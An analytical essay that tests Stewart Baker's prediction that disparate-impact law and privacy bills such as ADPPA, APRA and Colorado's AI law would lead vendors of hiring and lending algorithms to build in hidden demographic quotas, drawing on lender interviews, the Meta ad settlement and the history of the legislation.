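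Laufer and colleagues also found a problem that supports Baker's argument. On existing data, a plaintiff can almost always build a model that looks both more accurate and less unequal, because a complicated enough model can fit the known outcomes exactly. If courts accepted such models as alternatives, any employer could be held liable. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative would reasonably work on new applicants. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a way for a firm to show that it has searched enough. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) studies the opposite difficulty, in which plaintiffs who have little data and limited knowledge of the model they are challenging must prove that an alternative exists.

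### 4. Vendors and buyers will build in quotas by default

Baker wrote that buyers ask whether a product is biased and that many already require vendors to certify that it is not. The easiest and safest answer for the vendor, he argued, is to build a quota into the product. A federal judge later added to the pressure on vendors by ruling in July 2024 that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, can be liable as an agent of the employers who use it.

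The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Conclusion* denies that the doctrine imposes quotas and says it "demands only reasonable changes consistent with legitimate business needs". Bains calls the doctrine "entirely different from affirmative action". Both describe what the law requires, while Baker was predicting what companies worried about liability would do. His prediction can be tested only with evidence about how companies behave.

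The best evidence comes from lending, and it mostly goes against Baker. Liability does prompt lenders to review their models. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". But many lenders keep racial data from the people who build the models. Some modellers may not see the results of the disparity tests either, so they know they must change a model but not how. One institution gives its developers an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can run it, because after 150 tries they could in effect work out the demographic data.

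These lenders were also reluctant to give up accuracy. Some tolerated no loss at all, and some modellers would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a standard performance measure because the original scored 0.5. Many lenders wrote memos to justify a disparity instead of removing it. A few did more to reduce bias. One firm searched a large number of alternative models, and another used a form of adversarial training, which sets two networks against each other.

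Under pressure from civil rights groups, the online lender Upstart appointed an outside monitor, who found less discriminatory versions of its model. Upstart refused to adopt them because they were less accurate, although the monitor considered the loss of accuracy too small to matter.

The interviews are limited evidence because the interviewees were not a representative sample, and anyone who had built a secret racial target would be unlikely to describe it to a researcher. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also finalised its removal of disparate impact from its lending rules. Baker's prediction could be wrong for lending but right for hiring, because lenders lose money on bad loans, while a vendor of hiring software does not have to work with the people it recommends.

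In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads on Facebook. Meta's system had shown ads for housing in mostly black postcodes disproportionately to black users, and ads for housing in mostly white ones disproportionately to white users. Meta agreed to add a second algorithm, the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts the first one's outputs so that an ad's audience looks more like the population eligible to see it.

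*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduces the differences but raises what advertisers pay per person reached, so a given budget reaches fewer people. The settlement also lets Meta close a gap by showing the ads to fewer people overall. The researchers' own method reached more users in every group at a lower cost, so the added cost to advertisers was avoidable.

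Here legal pressure did lead a company to push its results toward a demographic benchmark. But the company agreed to this in a public settlement, not in secret. The government had alleged intentional discrimination, and the system affects who sees an ad, not who gets a home. Other settlements require less. Earnest, a student lender, agreed in 2025 to test its models for disparate impact, and SafeRent agreed to outside validation of its future scores.

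Baker cited Google's Gemini as a warning, because it produced images of black and Asian Nazis when users asked for German soldiers of the 1940s. He feared that similar adjustments in health care would be "much harder to spot". Gemini suggests that a vendor may build in demographic adjustments without being asked to. But it is poor evidence that disparate-impact law is the cause, since generating a picture of a soldier doesn't determine who gets a job or a loan.

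There is little evidence that liability leads to quotas in hiring software. Baker quoted McKinsey's advice on fairness constraints and a paper from the Harvard School of Public Health that recommended "inserting an artificial standard" to favour certain groups. These show that experts recommend such methods, but he named no vendor that had built a hidden target into a hiring or lending product.

### 5. Neither users nor applicants can see the quota

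A vendor trains its model long before an employer buys it. Baker argued that the employer may therefore never learn how much the model favours one group, and that a rejected applicant will know only that "the computer" judged them unsuitable.

In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) think that software is easier to check than people are. Anyone with access to a model can rerun it with one detail changed, while a manager cannot judge the same applicant twice with a fresh mind. They cite An and colleagues, who had language models evaluate about 361,000 résumés and found consistent racial and gender patterns.

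An auditor could look for a stealth quota by submitting pairs of invented applicants who differ only in proxies for their group, such as names, since a model trained under a penalty may use them to distinguish groups. With access to the model's internal state, an auditor could also use the method of Lohaus and colleagues to check how easily race or gender can be inferred from that state.

Lawsuits can expose hidden targets too. The Leadership Conference points out that plaintiffs in a disparate-impact case can demand the company's records, and may discover that a model does classify people by race or sex. They could then sue for disparate treatment. An Asian applicant who lost a place to a hidden quota could bring the same kind of claim, but would first need some reason to suspect the quota. Kim and Eisler concede that applicants often do not know an algorithm has judged them and see only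 their own result. Baker raises the same problem for applicants who lose out to hidden quotas.

Kim and Eisler would let testers submit invented applicants, give regulators a right to audit, and make companies report their results by group. They also suggest that worries about de facto quotas shrink when anyone can measure a model's outputs. That is doubtful, because although measurement shows whether a gap exists, an employer that must publish its selection rates has more reason to make them match. Figures of 22 and 18 could result from either finding a better model or swapping six people by group. An outsider would need paired tests or records of how the vendor trained and chose the model to know which happened. Baker asked for something similar in 2021, when he said that developers should disclose every time they "tweak these results" to meet a definition of fairness.

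## The federal and state rules that Baker criticised

Baker aimed his argument about quotas at particular texts, most of which were less strict than he made them sound.

### The White House blueprint

The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles, in October 2022. It used the term "algorithmic discrimination" for "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of race, sex or another protected characteristic.

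Baker thought the word "unjustified" meant nothing in practice. On The Volokh Conspiracy that month, he argued that the framework allowed no justification, because its details called for developers to mitigate any disparity that could cause meaningful harm to a protected group. On his podcast, he predicted quotas across "a vast swath of American life". Weaver disagreed, calling AI a source of "secondhand racism and sexism" that would persist until developers made algorithms explain their results.

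Baker was right that the details were stricter than the definition. They contained nothing like the business necessity defence. They advised developers to compare several models, choose the one with the least adverse impact, and reconsider using the system if they could not reduce a disparity enough. But mitigating a disparity does not necessarily mean eliminating it. The blueprint also warned developers against putting demographic information directly into a system, which is how many quotas would work. Baker could fairly have objected to its exception for systems meant to counter discrimination.

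Baker's claim that the blueprint "would force the elimination of disparities" is wrong mainly because companies could ignore the blueprint without breaking any law. It may have encouraged buyers to ask vendors about bias, as he expected, but the Trump administration dropped it in January 2025.

### Agency guidance

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that selling or using racially biased algorithms could break the law against unfair business practices. In April 2023 the FTC, the EEOC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement that existing discrimination and consumer law applied to automated systems. The EEOC followed in May with technical guidance on hiring software, telling employers that they could be liable for a tool that a vendor had designed. None of this created new duties. *Resetting Antidiscrimination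 Law in the Age of AI* describes such announcements as statements of intent to enforce existing law.

Baker's posts do not discuss these documents. He mentioned in passing that the Biden administration was pursuing "multiple anti-bias initiatives", but he wrote about agencies mainly as future interpreters of the privacy bills. In his first 2024 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he asked what the odds were that a Washington bureaucracy would not endorse race-based decisions as a "best practice". In his next post there, he warned that regulators could simply declare that an algorithm harms a group whenever the group gets less than its proportionate share of jobs or goods.

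The EEOC's guidance is weak evidence against that prediction. The agency could have demanded proportional results from hiring software but instead restated the ordinary Title VII test, including its business necessity defence. The privacy bills, however, lacked that defence, so the FTC would have had more freedom than the EEOC to demand such results.

The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025. The joint statement now has little practical force on disparate impact because all four signatories have retreated from the doctrine since 2025.

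### What the privacy bills required

The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), or ADPPA, was mainly meant to limit how companies collect and use personal data. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). Baker's 2024 post misdates the bill to 2023. The bill never reached a vote of the full House, for reasons unrelated to quotas. A 2024 memo by the lobbying firm Thorn Run, *The American Privacy Rights Act*, attributes this to Speaker Nancy Pelosi's fear that the bill would undermine California's privacy law and Senator Maria Cantwell's view that it gave individuals too weak a right to sue.

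In April 2024 Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers released a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). Both bills had a section on civil rights and algorithms that banned companies from using personal data in a way that discriminates by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex or disability, and required some companies to assess their algorithms.

ADPPA would not have required companies to eliminate disparate impacts, although Baker wrote in 2022 that it "expressly mandates the elimination of disparate impacts" in housing, education, employment and other fields. The bill would have required large companies with data on many people to assess their riskier algorithms every year and describe the steps they had taken or would take "to mitigate potential harms", including disparate impact. Companies that developed algorithms for important decisions would have had to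 evaluate the design, inputs and training data before release, "to reduce the risk" of the same harms. A firm that scores rental applicants could have complied by finding a gap between groups, correcting the way its model treated housing vouchers, and reporting that differences in payment history explained the rest of the gap.

The list of harms also included disparate impact by political party registration, which Baker called weird. On his reading, the rental firm would have had to give Democrats and Republicans equal results as well. The drafters more likely wanted companies to look for side effects.

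Supporters of ADPPA described it differently. Brody (2022), testifying to Congress for a civil rights group, said that it would make companies "test their algorithms for bias". The digital rights group Access Now, like Baker, saw a prohibition in the bill, writing that an early draft would "prohibit disparate impact in AI algorithms".

Baker could have made a better case from ADPPA's ban on discrimination, which applied to any use of data that "otherwise makes unavailable the equal enjoyment of goods or services" on the basis of a protected characteristic. In Inclusive Communities, the Supreme Court relied on the words "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act when it upheld disparate-impact claims under that law. A court could have read ADPPA the same way. Baker missed this, and when the ban reappeared in APRA he called it a "promising start". But a court that followed Inclusive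 Communities would probably also have adopted its safeguards, which let a defendant justify a policy by showing it serves a valid interest.

Baker's prediction about incentives is more plausible than his reading of the text. ADPPA would have required companies to send their assessments to the FTC within 30 days, and Thorn Run reports that the first draft of APRA would have made large companies publish theirs. A company that had to disclose its assessments would rather report no gap between groups than have to explain one.

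### Business necessity and the lifeguards

Baker was right that the bills had no business necessity defence. ADPPA came closest by requiring an assessment of the algorithm's "necessity and proportionality", which let a company record its reasons but gave it no protection in court. But the omission matters less than he thought, because a company needs a defence only if the law makes it liable for the disparity, and the assessment duties did not.

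Baker's example was a pool that uses a spreadsheet to rank lifeguard applicants by their swim test. If minorities did poorly, he wrote, the pool would have to adjust the spreadsheet until their scores were the same as everyone else's. ADPPA would not have applied to an ordinary spreadsheet, because it covered only machine learning and techniques of similar complexity. It also excluded data that an employer collects from job applicants and uses only for hiring.

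APRA's first draft defined an algorithm more broadly, in a way that could have included the spreadsheet. But it also excluded employee data, and Thorn Run found no substantial difference in the data the two bills covered. Baker mentioned the employee exclusion just before he brought up the lifeguards. "Employment" was on the bills' list of important fields, but its inclusion would have mattered mostly for businesses such as job boards and advertising platforms, not for an employer ranking its own applicants.

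His other favourite example, college admissions, fits the bills better, because both covered nonprofits, which include private universities such as Harvard. Neither bill covered state governments, so they probably would not have applied to the public universities that educate most American students.

### Whether the exceptions made quotas legal

The ban on discrimination had exceptions for "self-testing to prevent or mitigate unlawful discrimination" and for "diversifying an applicant, participant, or customer pool". DLA Piper (2024) lists similar exceptions in APRA's first draft. Baker thought these exceptions would let Harvard bring back the racial preferences that the Supreme Court struck down in 2023. He wrote that Harvard would call its freshman class a "participant pool" and say it was diversifying that pool. In Legal Insurrection's *ALERT* (April 2024), he wrote that the bill "provides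 immunity from claims of race discrimination".

The exceptions in ADPPA begin with the words "This subsection shall not apply". They limit the bill's own ban and do not mention any other law. Harvard takes federal money, so Title VI would still forbid it to discriminate by race, and a rejected Asian applicant could still sue under that law. Title VII would still apply to employers, and the Fair Housing Act to landlords. Courts rarely conclude that Congress has repealed a civil rights law unless Congress says so.

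Baker could have pointed instead to the phrase "Notwithstanding any other provision of law", which introduces ADPPA's assessment duties. A university might argue that those duties override Title VI. That argument is weak because the university can obey both laws by assessing an algorithm and reducing its risks without preferring anyone by race.

The word "pool" is a problem, however. Diversifying an applicant pool most naturally means getting more kinds of people to apply, for example by advertising in new places. But a "customer pool" could mean either the people a company tries to attract or the people it accepts. Under the second meaning, a company could prefer some customers by sex without breaking the new ban, and the preference would remain legal where no other law forbade it. The bill would have left that existing gap in the law open, which is much less than the immunity Baker described.

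### APRA's three drafts

APRA changed twice in under three months.

| Draft | Rules on algorithms | Baker's response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2024 | Assessments that name disparate impact as a harm, a ban on discrimination with exceptions, and a right to opt out | Delete both sections |
| 21 May 2024 | Much the same, but without the words "disparate impact" | An improvement that could still encourage quotas |
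| 20 June 2024 | None | "A complete victory" |

The second draft, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), called for companies to assess potential harm to "an individual or group of individuals on the basis of protected characteristics". Baker argued that protecting groups from harm leads quickly to quotas. But a group can also be harmed by a plain error, such as when a face recognition system makes more mistakes about its members. The draft also moved the job of writing guidance on these assessments to the Commerce Department, which could make rules only about how companies submitted them. The draft therefore gave regulators less room than Baker feared, although guidance can influence companies without binding them.

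A subcommittee approved the second draft by voice vote on 23 May, about 36 hours after its release, according to IAPP's *Proposed American Privacy Rights Act clears US House subcommittee*. The third draft dropped both the civil rights section and the right to opt out of algorithmic decisions. Members introduced it as a bill on 25 June, but the House cancelled the full committee's session on it two days later, according to Hunton's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates* (2024). Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024) attributes the cancellation to Republican opposition to letting individuals sue. APRA expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

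Baker took credit for the changes. In his last post on the bill, on The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that there was "no doubt" that committee members and staff had been reading his posts and modifying the bill in response, though he admitted he had never learned who they were. Both rewrites did follow his criticism, but he gave no other evidence.

The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed* reported another explanation from Joe Jones, of a professional association for privacy specialists. He thought that the deletions probably came from "horse trading", and that lawmakers can derail a privacy bill by adding too much to it. The two explanations could both be true, since Baker's posts may have given Republicans a reason to object, and the sponsors may then have traded the provisions away for support.

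Civil rights groups objected strongly. The Record reported that 55 organisations asked the committee to delay its session and restore the protections. In *Lawyers Committee Opposes New Draft of American Privacy Rights Act*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called a privacy law without discrimination rules "a house with no foundation" and urged members to vote no. Tech Policy Press' *US Congress Must Restore Fairness Protections to Privacy Bill* argued that APRA would still be the best chance for consumer privacy if Congress restored the fairness checks.

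The groups lost the opt-out section, which would have made companies tell people that an algorithm was judging them and give "meaningful information" about how it worked. Baker called this "better than nothing", though he doubted that the information would reveal a hidden preference, or that Harvard's staff would give a fair hearing to a student who opted out. He still wanted the section removed, although without it a rejected applicant would have had even less chance of discovering a stealth quota.

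Similar duties have since returned in another bill. The AI Civil Rights Act, proposed in December 2025, would require pre-release evaluations and annual assessments and let individuals sue, according to AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025).

### Baker's draft statute

Baker did not think deleting the provisions was enough, because companies could adopt quotas without them. In his second 2024 post, he offered "a very rough cut" of a law against stealth quotas and suggested that conservative states could pass it if Congress did not.

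The draft would bar anyone from having an algorithm "modified, trained, prompted, rewarded or otherwise engineered" using a protected characteristic, whether to affect its outcomes or to produce a particular distribution of them. The only exception is for remedying proven discrimination that "directly and proximately affected the data". Even then, people disadvantaged by the change must be told whenever the altered algorithm is used on them, and they may challenge it.

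The notice rule is the best part of the draft. The employer in the earlier example swaps six people by group to meet the four-fifths rule. If the exception applied, the employer could run the original model beside the altered one, see which six people had lost their places, and tell them. That would answer Baker's complaint that victims of a hidden quota never find out. Notice would be harder to give for a system such as Facebook's housing ads, where millions of people might or might not have seen a particular ad.

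The ban in Baker's draft is too broad. Suppose a face recognition system makes more mistakes about dark-skinned people because its training set has too few of them. The developer adds several thousand photos of dark-skinned faces, and the errors fall. Baker favoured this remedy, and in the same post he listed better training sets among the improvements that had largely solved the problem. Yet his draft appears to forbid it, because the developer picked the photos by skin colour in order to change the system's results. The exception would not help unless somebody had proved that discrimination caused the shortage of photos, and often the developer just used whatever photos were easy to get.

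Baker might have replied that better accuracy is not an "outcome" as he meant the word, or that a developer could collect photos from a wider population without choosing them by race. The second reply would allow some projects, but a developer who knows exactly which faces are missing would have to avoid looking for them. Amazon would have had a similar problem with the recruiting tool that marked down women. Its engineers could not have used sex to correct the tool without first proving an act of discrimination behind the old résumés.

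A narrower ban could allow changes that make an algorithm more accurate for one group without making it less accurate for another. This would fit Baker's preference for improving accuracy first and using identity-based adjustments only as a last resort.

### Colorado

Colorado adopted SB 24-205, the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination, on 17 May 2024. In a note added to his second post, Baker wrote that Colorado had become the first state "to impose stealth quotas" on AI developers. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as a condition in which an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. Baker thought this definition might cover only deliberate discrimination but was much more likely to include disparate impact.

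He was probably right about that, since the definition mentions "impact" separately from "treatment". But he read "impact" without the word "unlawful", which applies to both. If another law permits an employer to use a job-related test despite its uneven results, those results are not unlawful, and Colorado's definition would not cover them. The definition therefore seems to adopt the usual defences along with the disparate impact doctrine. Developers would still have had to guess what was unlawful in fields where the law on disparate impact is unsettled.

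The law required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It also did not require equal results, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it. One of its exceptions gave Baker grounds for a stronger objection. It covered systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This exception was more explicit than those he had attacked in APRA, though it could not override federal civil rights law either.

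Colorado never enforced the law. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's as one that might force models to produce false results to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. This criticism resembles Baker's complaint that developers would sacrifice accuracy for proportional results. Trump could not repeal a state law by executive order, but he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

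Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated equal protection. A federal court paused enforcement that month without deciding whether the law was constitutional. In May the state replaced the law with SB 26-189.

The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. It keeps duties to tell people when software plays a significant part in an important decision about them, to explain a decision that goes against them, and to give them a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review. These duties resemble the opt-out section of APRA more than the rules that Baker thought would produce quotas. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws, including its law on disparate impact, still apply to decisions made with software.
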